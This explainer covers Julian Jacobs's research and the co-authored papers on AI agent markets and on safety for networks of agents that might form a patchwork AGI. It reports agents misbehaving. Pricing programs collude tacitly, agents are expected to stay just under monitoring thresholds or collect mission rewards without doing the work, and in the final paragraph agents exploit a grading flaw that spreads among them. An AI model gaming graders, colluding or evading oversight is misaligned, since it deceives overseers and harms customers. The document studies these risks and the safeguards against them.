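# Julian Jacobs on AI agent markets, distributed AGI and the future of work

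## Julian Jacobs's career and the kinds of work he has published

Julian Jacobs is a political economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect work, inequality and politics. He is a doctoral candidate in politics at the University of Oxford and works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Most of what he has written under his own name is about workers: whether government training helps people whose jobs disappear, what people get from a job besides pay, and why automation seems to push some voters towards populist parties.

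He has also co-authored two papers on a more speculative subject, markets for AI agents. Companies now deploy these agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and the agents are starting to deal with one another as well as with people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposed that agents should trade in digital markets with deliberately chosen rules. Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argued that such markets could also help to keep large groups of agents safe.

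### Career and affiliations

Jacobs studied philosophy, politics and economics at Brown University, then did a master's degree in political science and political economy at the London School of Economics on a Fulbright scholarship. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, lists both degrees without dates and describes him as an affiliate and current doctoral candidate.

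The earliest firm date for a position Jacobs held is 15 September 2023, when he described himself in the slides for *Spatial Inequality in AI Industry Growth* (Jacobs, 2023) as a doctoral candidate at Oxford and a senior economist at the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF).

By spring 2024 he was a Google Public Policy Fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. ITIF published three of his commentaries between 25 April and 11 June 2024, on AI in health care, outsourced IT work in the Global South and productivity. He held the fellowship at ITIF, not at Google, and ITIF's affiliated Center for Data Innovation describes it the same way. But in the notes to *Harnessing AI for Economic Growth While Ensuring Equality with Julian Jacobs* (2025), an episode of the podcast AI, Government, and the Future,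 the producers called him a "Public Policy Fellow at Google", which sounds like a job inside the company. They also listed him at OMFIF and as research lead of an Oxford group on AI policy and inequality. The episode was a rerun, so these titles may predate its March 2025 release.

According to ITIF, Jacobs previously worked at the Brookings Institution (a Washington research institute), Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety, University College London and the Office of Barack Obama. The Oxford Martin group adds the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy. Neither gives dates for these posts.

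The sources don't make clear when Jacobs worked at Google DeepMind or whether he still does. ITIF already listed the company as a past employer while he was a fellow at ITIF. In May 2025, Brookings introduced him only as an Oxford doctoral student. But both joint papers, from September and December 2025, give Google DeepMind as his affiliation, and the Windfall Trust called him an "AI Policy Researcher" there when it republished one of his essays. The Oxford Martin group writes that he "has worked" for the company, which could describe a past or current job.

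Two documents from 2026 give clearer evidence of Jacobs's affiliations. Google DeepMind's web page for *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) marks Jordan Canedy, but not Jacobs, as an external author. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) listed his affiliations on 10 November 2026 as the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind. It is safe to conclude that he held both affiliations that month. It is unclear when he joined Google DeepMind, whether he had a break, and whether the post is full-time.

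### Essays, data and joint papers

Jacobs was already combining economics and politics in 2023. In his slides from that year, he showed how AI innovation clusters on the American west coast, drawing on an analysis with Mark Muro and Sifan Liu. To study polarisation, he then used a long-running American election survey with 26,311 respondents to compare the third of people most exposed to AI with the third least exposed. He ended by complaining that discussions of AI safety often leave out inequality, especially geographic inequality.

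His best-known theme since then is retraining, or publicly funded courses meant to move displaced or low-income workers into new jobs. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025), written for Brookings, reviews six decades of American programmes. *AI & the Retraining Challenge* covers much the same history and adds proposals, including that AI companies help to forecast which jobs will shrink or grow. Both are review essays, for which Jacobs collected no data of his own. He weighed randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a place on a course, and observational studies, in which researchers compare people who trained with similar people who did not. He came away sceptical that retraining will do much for workers displaced by AI.

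In 2026 he began to publish larger data sets of his own. With Canedy, of the Forecasting Research Institute, he analysed about 23 million records from the main federal programme for job-seekers in the United States. For *What is Work For?* he surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what ties them to their jobs. Both studies are observational. Jacobs and Canedy can describe what happened to people who went through the programme, but they have no randomly chosen comparison group who stayed out. In the survey, Jacobs asked people to imagine giving up work for a guaranteed income, and their answers may differ from what they would actually do.

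The research organisation More in Common ran the survey with funding from Google DeepMind, which builds AI and so has a stake in how the public understands its effect on jobs. That connection is relevant even though Jacobs includes the usual notice in both 2026 papers that the views may not be those of his institutions, and neither paper describes governments as well prepared for a shock to employment.

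The joint papers on AI agents, by contrast, are conceptual. In them, Jacobs and his co-authors define terms, sort possible futures into types, borrow devices from finance and corporate law, and propose designs. They ran no experiments or simulations and gathered no data. Their factual claims about how agents behave, such as that a more capable AI assistant tends to negotiate a better deal for its user, come from other people's experiments. In the safety paper, Tomašev and colleagues list 27 kinds of safeguard and concede that many are not yet fully developed in practice. In the earlier paper, they call a purely theoretical approach insufficient and ask for supervised pilot schemes. The case for agent markets therefore rests, for now, on reasoning and analogy, which can justify building a pilot but can't show that it will work.

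### Whose claims are they?

Nenad Tomašev is the first author of both joint papers and Matija Franklin the second. Jacobs is fourth of seven on *Virtual Agent Economies*, after Joel Leibo and before William Cunningham, Iason Gabriel and Simon Osindero. He is third of five on *Distributional AGI Safety*, followed by Sébastien Krier and Osindero. In computer science the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, but an outsider can infer very little from the order of the middle names.

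The authors write as "we" throughout the papers, so every claim is a shared position. Jacobs has put his name to these claims, but nobody outside the team can know how much he contributed to any one of them, so "Jacobs argues" would give him too much individual credit. The claims are not company policy either. *Virtual Agent Economies* ends with a notice that the opinions are the authors' personal views.

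Jacobs's own research is visible in one part of that paper. Tomašev and colleagues recommend training that helps people work alongside AI agents, but they warn that training alone won't be enough and cite Jacobs's 2025 essay for the limits of retraining. They also recommend a stronger safety net, with measures such as portable benefits and negative income taxes, under which the state tops up low earnings. Jacobs may well have contributed to this passage, though the citation is weak evidence of who wrote it.

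Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero have continued the research on agents without Jacobs. The bibliography of *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the papers they wrote with him and a later one, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the three of them alone. This makes it more likely that Jacobs brought a labour economist's knowledge to a project that others had started. His role is clearer in his publications on retraining and the meaning of work, which he wrote alone or as the first of two authors.

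### AI agents, AGI and alignment

An AI agent is built around a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. On its own, the model stops after each reply. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent as a language model combined with an ordinary program that keeps the model running over time and on task. Typically, the program gives the model a goal and processes its reply. If the reply calls for an action, such as a web search or a payment, the program carries it out, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. An agent can therefore spend money or sign up for a service without anyone approving each step, which makes it a kind of economic actor.

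Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no single agreed definition. In the safety paper, it means a general-purpose AI system that can do any task humans can routinely do, so a system that excelled only at mathematics would not qualify. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network of agents might qualify even if no single agent in it could, a hypothesis they call patchwork AGI.

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act as people intend and within limits they can accept. Most of the methods apply to one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judging with an AI that checks answers against written principles. Process supervision rewards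 sound reasoning steps as well as a correct result. Developers can also look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

All of this assumes that a developer has one particular system to test. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would suit a world in which one institution builds the first AGI as a single product, since the institution could test and correct the system before release. They worry about harm that no such test would catch. They cite 2020 research by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. There is little to object to in any one program, because it is raising profits as its owner asked. Customers lose out because of how the programs respond to each other.

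### Why economists look at rules

Economists have long worked on problems like this. They often assume that people and firms will act in their own interest, and ask which rules would still make the overall result tolerable. Market designers put this into practice by setting a market's prices, entry conditions and penalties so that self-interested behaviour produces useful results.

If thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, and customers cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one, the careless one wins the business. Even well-intentioned developers then face pressure to cut the checks. Economists call this adverse selection, and lecturing developers does little to fix it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers recognise and will pay extra for, which would reward developers for caution. They admit that this is hard to get right, because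 the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance.

The other recurring idea in the joint papers is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. Pollution is the textbook case. Economists associate the remedy, a tax equal to the damage, with Arthur Pigou, who wrote about it in 1920. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, and pays nothing for doing so.

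Let *b* be what a new entry is worth to the agent's owner, *c* the owner's cost of adding it, and *e* the cost to all the other users. The owner will add the entry whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the users as a group, including the owner, gain only if *b* is greater than *c* + *e*. Suppose the entry is worth 3 cents to the owner, costs 1 cent to add and costs the others 5 cents in wasted searching. The owner gains 2 cents by adding it, while the group as a whole loses 3 cents. With a fee of 5 cents, the owner would lose 3 cents by adding the entry, so it stays out without anyone having to give the agent better values.

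It is difficult to know *e*. Tomašev and colleagues would have an algorithm set the fee when text is submitted, partly by measuring how closely it resembles verified entries. The fee would be high for text that is 95% redundant and very low for new, checkable information. But resemblance is only a proxy for harm, and they point out that some duplication is harmless or even welcome. They add that wider use would need separate ways of valuing information for each kind of problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. An agent could similarly lower its fee by rewording old material until it looked new.

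## The design argument for separate markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues ask what rules an economy of AI agents would need and how closely it should be tied to the human economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. In programming, a sandbox is a closed space where untested software can run without damaging anything else. The name is slightly misleading here, because Tomašev and colleagues do not expect these markets to become separate from the human economy on their own, and do not want the separation to be complete.

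### Four kinds of agent economy

"Virtual Agent Economies" sorts agent economies into four cases by their origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if someone builds the economy for a purpose, and spontaneous if the economy develops as many people and firms adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other.

| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
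|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Agents simply take part in the existing human economy | Agents trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is awkward in practice |
| Intentional | Early proposals for AI sandboxes | Sealed markets for safe experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues develop the spontaneous and impermeable case least, saying only that practical difficulties in trading between humans and AIs may or may not create some separation. They also treat permeability as a matter of degree. A fully sealed economy would be useless because nothing the agents produced could reach a person.

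They expect a spontaneous and permeable economy unless someone intervenes. Shared technical standards already let agents communicate with each other and use outside tools, so an economy can form without anyone planning it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) explain that individual people and firms have good reason to use agents because they make it much cheaper to search, compare offers and negotiate.

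*AI Agent Economics* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for spontaneous trade. The researchers gave agents built on GPT and DeepSeek models no economic strategy. Once the researchers introduced verified work and made access to it scarce, the agents began making transfers and loans and exchanging votes for access. But the researchers had still designed the economy by deciding what the agents could own and transfer.

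A cautious company can keep its agents separate, but it would give up outside customers and suppliers while barely lowering the risk of a wider crisis. If enough companies did the same, everyone would be safer, including rivals that had stayed connected. Each company therefore has a reason to connect even if all of them would prefer more insulation. This is what Tomašev and colleagues mean by calling permeability a collective action problem. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where applications that take little effort help each job-seeker but leave many firms with several times as many to read.

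### Contagion and the flash crash

The main argument for insulation is about speed. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If one program sells and the price drops, others may sell in response, and the cycle can repeat many times before a person steps in. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links the "flash crash" of 2010 to such interactions. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will trade at similar speeds across much more of the economy, and that a crash among them could spread to ordinary businesses and households.

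The losses in the 2010 flash crash were brief, so it is stronger evidence that fast programs can disrupt a market than that they can cause lasting damage outside it. A stock exchange also differs from an economy of agents that book hotels and rent computing power, because thousands of traders on an exchange hold the same assets. The analogy works best if many agents react to the same news in the same way.

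Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found evidence that they do. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained was more alike among the more capable models. That matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a large crowd, while shared ones don't. If *N* agents make errors with variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

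(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The part divided by *N* shrinks as more agents join, but *ρσ*² stays the same. Ross and colleagues put *ρσ*² at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of agents would only roughly halve the variance.

They then simulated a market for one asset. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. But when every agent read the same commentary saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous, came in every round and told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the effect may be due to agents simply following instructions.

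Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010 and found that adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed the effect. Ordinary, connected markets can have those too, which weakens the case for separation. Separation may also come too late in finance, since Wang and Saxena report that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026.

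### Agent currencies and shared credit

One way to insulate the human economy would be to give agents their own money. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same accommodation for different users. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which the first can later spend on something its user cares about more. People could exchange the currency for ordinary money only under rules, with some human oversight. If prices among agents collapsed, the exchange points would be natural places to contain the damage.

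This would protect people only as long as they had little at stake in the agent currency. The more they could buy with it, the more they would lose if it collapsed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest several smaller currencies as a possible compromise. Each would be tied to a particular community or goal, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread. They borrow the idea from local currencies that towns and voluntary groups already issue. Early studies of these currencies found more community participation, but also obstacles to adoption.

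An agent economy would also have to pay agents that the customer never sees. Suppose a user asks Agent 1 for a report. Agent 1 gets help from Agent 2, which relies on Agent 3, which relies on Agent 4. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along this chain according to how useful each contribution was. Agents that contribute more could charge more and build a reputation, which would encourage them to specialise. They leave open how to measure usefulness. If the report is worth 10 credits but would be worthless if either of two agents had not contributed, each can claim to have added all 10.

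### Equal budgets and unequal agents

The paper's most developed mechanism is an auction adapted from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people bidding for an island's resources, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. In the paper's version, every user starts with the same amount of agent currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

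Dworkin's standard of fairness is the envy test. A division passes if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Equal budgets should help a division pass, because people who face the same prices can then afford one another's purchases, so each presumably prefers what they chose.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and count leftover credits at face value. Ana values a priority slot at 80 and a dataset at 40, while Ben values the slot at 30 and the dataset at 70. Ana pays 60 for the slot and Ben pays 50 for the dataset. In the last row, Ana's weaker agent pays 100 for the same slot.

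| Case | Value of own bundle | Value of the other's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, paying 60 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Ben, paying 50 | 70 + 50 = 120 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Ana, paying 100 | 80 + 0 = 80 | 40 + 50 = 90 |

At first neither envies the other. After her agent's bad bid, Ana would rather have Ben's dataset and 50 leftover credits. She had enough credits to get a better result, but her agent wasn't good enough. Equal budgets therefore don't make up for the difference between unequal agents. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy. This is a serious concession because they introduce the auction partly as a remedy for unequal agents.

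They base their concern on an experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine language models haggled over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at each budget, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation to agree on a price.

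Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that all the relevant pairs of agents had completed to estimate how much a weak agent costs its user. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak sellers took in about 9.5% less than a strong seller against the same strong buyer, and GPT-3.5 took in 14.13% less. Weak buyers paid about 1–2% more. These are percentages of the sale price, so the loss as a share of the seller's profit would be larger. The average payment was about $1.4 million, which suggests that expensive property dominates the result.

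Some agents also broke their instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison went over its user's budget in 11.76% of cases, compared with 0.36% for GPT-4o mini. Zhu and colleagues did little to tune the prompts and acknowledge that real negotiations may differ from their simulation.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to the auction's starting conditions. The company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' actual belongings without checking back with them. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

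Anthropic ran the market three more times to study the agents. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

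Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. People compared their own results across runs rather than with a colleague's, so this was not quite an envy test. Still, it shows a problem with using envy as a standard. If people can't tell that a weak agent has cost them money, an auction could pass an envy test and still leave them worse off. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, so other people might be less trusting or more attentive.

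Equal credits also don't change how many agents a person has. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent, having a good one and having many. It adds that people with identical agents may still get different results because some use them better. Iason Gabriel co-wrote both this paper and *Virtual Agent Economies*. A budget can cap what a large team of agents spends in an auction, but not what the team does with its purchases afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues expect the gaps to matter more as agents negotiate more often, in what they call high-frequency negotiation.

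### Prices without people

The auction can send resources where people value them most only if its prices reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain when agents' mistakes would not distort prices. The market must be large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. The correlated behaviour that Ross and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt that the mistakes would be independent.

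Hadfield and Koh also warn that worthwhile deals may fall through if everyone bargains through a patient agent. Each person may want such an agent because it can hold out for a better price.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an experiment reported in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They used a double auction, as stock exchanges do, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid and an asking price meet. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith found that small groups of traders in such auctions soon settle near the price at which supply equals demand, even though each person knows only their own price limit.

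Struski and colleagues replaced the people with 11 buyer agents and 11 seller agents, whose private price limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25. Theory predicts six trades a round at $2, for a total gain of $7.50. They ran five rounds of up to 300 turns and repeated the experiment ten times for each of three models. No group fully settled at the predicted price. By the last round, prices typically differed from it by 3.5% in Smith's human group, 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

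The larger GPT model did worst at completing trades. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and waiting for the other side to give in, so rounds often ended before they agreed. They captured 36% to 67% of the possible gains, depending on the round, while GPT-5.4 mini captured 79% to 91%. Struski and colleagues accept that more time might have produced more trades. They also told the agents to maximise profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of no deal, so different instructions might help.

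Agents can have the opposite fault and settle too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search system gave them the three best matches. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

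These failures partly support the design argument, because they suggest that rules matter a great deal. For example, an operator could hold back all offers until a deadline so that speed gave no advantage. But the failures are also evidence against simply copying auctions that work for people.

### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which agents would work towards public goals rather than only serve their own users. They take the term from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on directing markets towards such goals. An agent economy could reward progress on a problem such as climate change or pandemics, with payments in a special currency and automatic checks on the results.

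They acknowledge that mission-oriented policy has yet to deliver in many areas, and they discuss five criticisms that Kirchherr and colleagues published in 2023:

- **Normativity bias:** a mission can reduce a complicated problem to a simple goal that its designers assume is good. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the goals need critical examination.
- **Top-down governance:** central planners make mistakes and become entangled with private interests. The reply is to recognise these failures and leave room for decentralised efforts.
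- **Stakeholder monotony:** too narrow a group takes part. Tomašev and colleagues agree that top-down policy can undervalue the contribution of non-governmental organisations.
- **Winner-picking:** officials may favour particular firms or technologies. The markets should instead reward outcomes, whoever achieves them.
- **Unintended consequences:** an environmental mission might, for instance, hold back growth in poorer countries. Planners should allow for a large degree of uncertainty.

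Most of these replies accept the criticism and ask for better design. Tomašev and colleagues go further and conjecture that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because code and payments can steer them directly. Even if this is true, it helps with carrying out a mission, not with choosing one. They assume a democratic process has already produced a clear and legitimate goal, which is much of what the critics doubt. They also warn that agents may learn to collect the reward without doing the intended work, in which case easier coordination could lead them to pursue the wrong target faster.

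### Identity and oversight

All these schemes need a way to establish who is trading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that are hard to forge. A marketplace might issue one to a seller's agent after a successful sale. The agent can then show it to a later buyer, whose agent can check the marketplace's signature. The buyer still has to trust the marketplace.

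Equal budgets also give people a reason to open multiple accounts. If every account receives 100 credits, a person who opens 50 gets 5,000. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems rely on connections to people they have already verified, and others scan the iris. Tomašev and colleagues describe proof of personhood as a controlled point of permeability, because it deliberately ties an account inside the agent economy to a person outside it.

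They also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it can afford something without revealing its budget. Zhu and colleagues found a need for this, because some buyers disclosed their budgets and then paid more than the retail price. But those agents had been told to keep the budget private unless disclosure was necessary. Cryptography can remove the need to disclose a budget, but an agent could still reveal it anyway.

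Better information may not improve agent markets as much as human ones. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports experiments on services where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. Making the service verifiable consistently improved efficiency among people, but not among AI agents. Agent markets were most efficient when the sellers had instructions to care about others. These results count against the hope that good rules can make up for flaws in agents' values.

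Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of supervision. Automated monitors would watch transactions as they happen, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or wider instability. Automated adjudicators would take the flagged cases, temporarily freeze accounts or transactions and collect evidence. Human experts would decide the most complex, novel or serious cases. A tamper-proof record of the agents' actions would let investigators reconstruct what went wrong.

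The division of labour makes sense, since people can't review thousands of transactions a second. But it leaves most decisions to AI, and monitors built on similar models might miss the same things as the agents they watch. Even a perfect record doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a company.

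### The limits of markets

Tomašev and colleagues do not think markets can decide everything. Because an auction reflects only the preferences of people whose agents take part, the researchers want other arrangements for those who have no agent or don't want one. They accept that a fairer division can reduce the total benefit and that cultures disagree about what is fair. They also accept that markets represent some human needs poorly, that some goods should not be exchangeable for others, and that some decisions may always need a person.

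Their suggested pilots are therefore modest: managing a university campus's energy grid, a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. They could test whether agents bid sensibly and whether residents think the results are fair. They would be less useful for testing contagion, because the failure of a pilot small enough to be safe is unlikely to affect the wider economy.

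## The hypothesis that general intelligence could emerge from many agents

AI agents in a market might, without anyone planning it, become far more capable together than any of them is alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, posted in December 2025 and later revised, Tomašev, Jacobs and their colleagues argue that AGI could first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which could do every routine human task by itself. Testing each agent separately would then miss the capabilities that matter most, those of the group, so they propose safeguards for the network and its rules as well as for individual agents.

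### How a patchwork could form

The main example is a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. The group can produce an analysis that none of its members could produce alone.

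The example is already a little dated, since many agents can now search, read documents and run code, and one of them could probably write the whole report. The stronger argument is that, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also build agents for particular kinds of work, which can make an agent better at that work and worse at everything else. The result would be a large supply of specialists with complementary skills.

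Specialist agents need a way to find each other and hand over work, which shared communication protocols provide. How quickly a dense network forms would depend on how easily firms can replace human labour with agents. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it, and the same may be true of agents. But if common standards make agents almost free to integrate, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

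Capability could grow gradually as agents gain skills, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose a job has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The whole job then succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If better orchestration raises each step to 95%, the job succeeds 77% of the time, even though no agent has gained a new skill. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from one another.

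The idea has a clear precedent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the researcher Eric Drexler. He described Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of AI systems that each do a limited job and together cover everything people want done, including building more AI. Drexler presented this largely as a safer alternative to a single powerful agent with its own long-term goals. Tomašev and colleagues cited him only in a list of sources in the first version of their paper and credit him more fully in the revised version. They are more worried than Drexler that the collection could itself behave like an agent.

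### How to recognise one

A developer can test a new model before release, but a network of agents has no release date or clear boundary. Tomašev and colleagues fear that nobody would immediately notice a patchwork AGI. They want monitors to look for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can solve, especially if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Software would map which agents deal with each other and search for a tightly connected cluster that may be turning into an "intelligence core".

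Such a cluster would be hard to track because owners can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can create helpers. Some members may be human, and they might supply legal standing, trusted relationships or physical labor without knowing what the larger system is doing.

These signs would also pick up groups that are very good at only one thing, such as trading. To show that a group is general, someone would have to give it a wide range of ordinary human tasks, and a loose network may have nobody to accept them. Researchers also disagree about what should count as general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that millions of narrow experts would qualify, even without the compression and analogy that some consider essential. The safety paper sets a stricter standard, since it also requires the experts to be able to combine their skills.

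### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues arrange their safeguards in four layers, an approach known as defence in depth, because they do not expect any single one to be enough.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents behave together | Circuit breakers, taxes, bonds, capability caps |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for each agent | Alignment, a reliable off switch, containment |
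| Monitoring and oversight | Catch new kinds of failure | Risk indicators, human overseers, forensic tools |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Liability, insurance, technical standards |

Circuit breakers come from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices move too far. In an agent market, the triggers could include a surge in transactions, one group taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response might start with raising costs or limiting the speed of particular agents, and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Because agents may learn to stay just under a known limit, Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers hidden and change them. But this also makes it harder for honest users to plan or to challenge an unfair halt.

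Besides the fee on redundant data described earlier, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on the economist James Tobin's proposal to tax currency trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that settles a deal in ten messages would pay one cent, while one that sends a million would pay $1,000. The tax would discourage agents from flooding others with offers, but it would also fall on useful activity that takes many small messages, such as checking a sensor.

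An agent taking on a riskier job would first place a bond in escrow, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. The money would go to an insurance pool or to whoever suffered the harm. If an agent can gain *g* by misbehaving and has a chance *p* of being caught, a bond *B* deters it only when *pB* is greater than *g*. For a gain of $1,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the bond must exceed $5,000. A bond that large could exclude small firms, and no realistic bond would cover a catastrophe. Bonds also work poorly when the damage comes from many agents that each did something harmless.

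The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to collude. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually returned to high prices, which gave each program an incentive to keep its price up. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in circles or supposedly independent sellers fixing prices. Tacit collusion is harder to prove, since similar prices can also result from similar costs.

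Capability caps are meant to prevent a group of agents from rapidly making itself more powerful. If a group takes over too much computing power, creates new agents too quickly or suddenly improves on a test, the market could quarantine it and restrict its resources. Barriers between sub-markets would also stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that retrieves data. In an emergency, operators could disable tools that let agents modify themselves. But customers also want rapid improvement, so operators would face pressure to set the caps high.

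The baseline layer covers individual agents. An off switch must also stop any work an agent has passed to others, which requires a reliable record of who delegated what. Agents would screen incoming material for attempts to manipulate them and would have limited permissions in case the screening failed.

Insurance and liability would apply pressure from outside the market. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. But they would have little past experience to base premiums on, and a failure across many agents at once could produce more claims than an insurer can pay. Treating a group of agents like a company for liability is also hard, because a company has a registration, assets and directors, while a patchwork of agents that formed by accident may have none of these. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent's identity tied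 to a legal owner before the agent enters the market.

### When safeguards fail together

Much of the benefit of four layers depends on their having different weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues say the framework would be robust enough if its parts mostly failed independently. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous failures. If the misses are independent, only 0.01% of these failures get past all four layers (0.1⁴). If the layers always miss the same cases, 10% get past all four, the same as with one layer.

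Even a small overlap between the layers makes them miss far more failures. If the four layers catch or miss a failure together in one case out of ten and act independently in the other nine, they miss about 1% of failures overall, 100 times as many as four fully independent layers would.

Some overlap is likely because AI appears in several layers. It would trade, decide whether an agent should lose its bond, watch for systemic risks and help test the defences. If one base model does all these jobs, a single blind spot could affect them all. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar trading errors, which suggests that even switching between leading models may not help enough.

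Copies of a model don't always behave alike, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found a flaw in a grading system, and the exploit spread through their shared library in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter responded by auditing, boycotting or complaining. So agents built on one model can catch each other's misconduct, but these agents were too slow to stop it from spreading.

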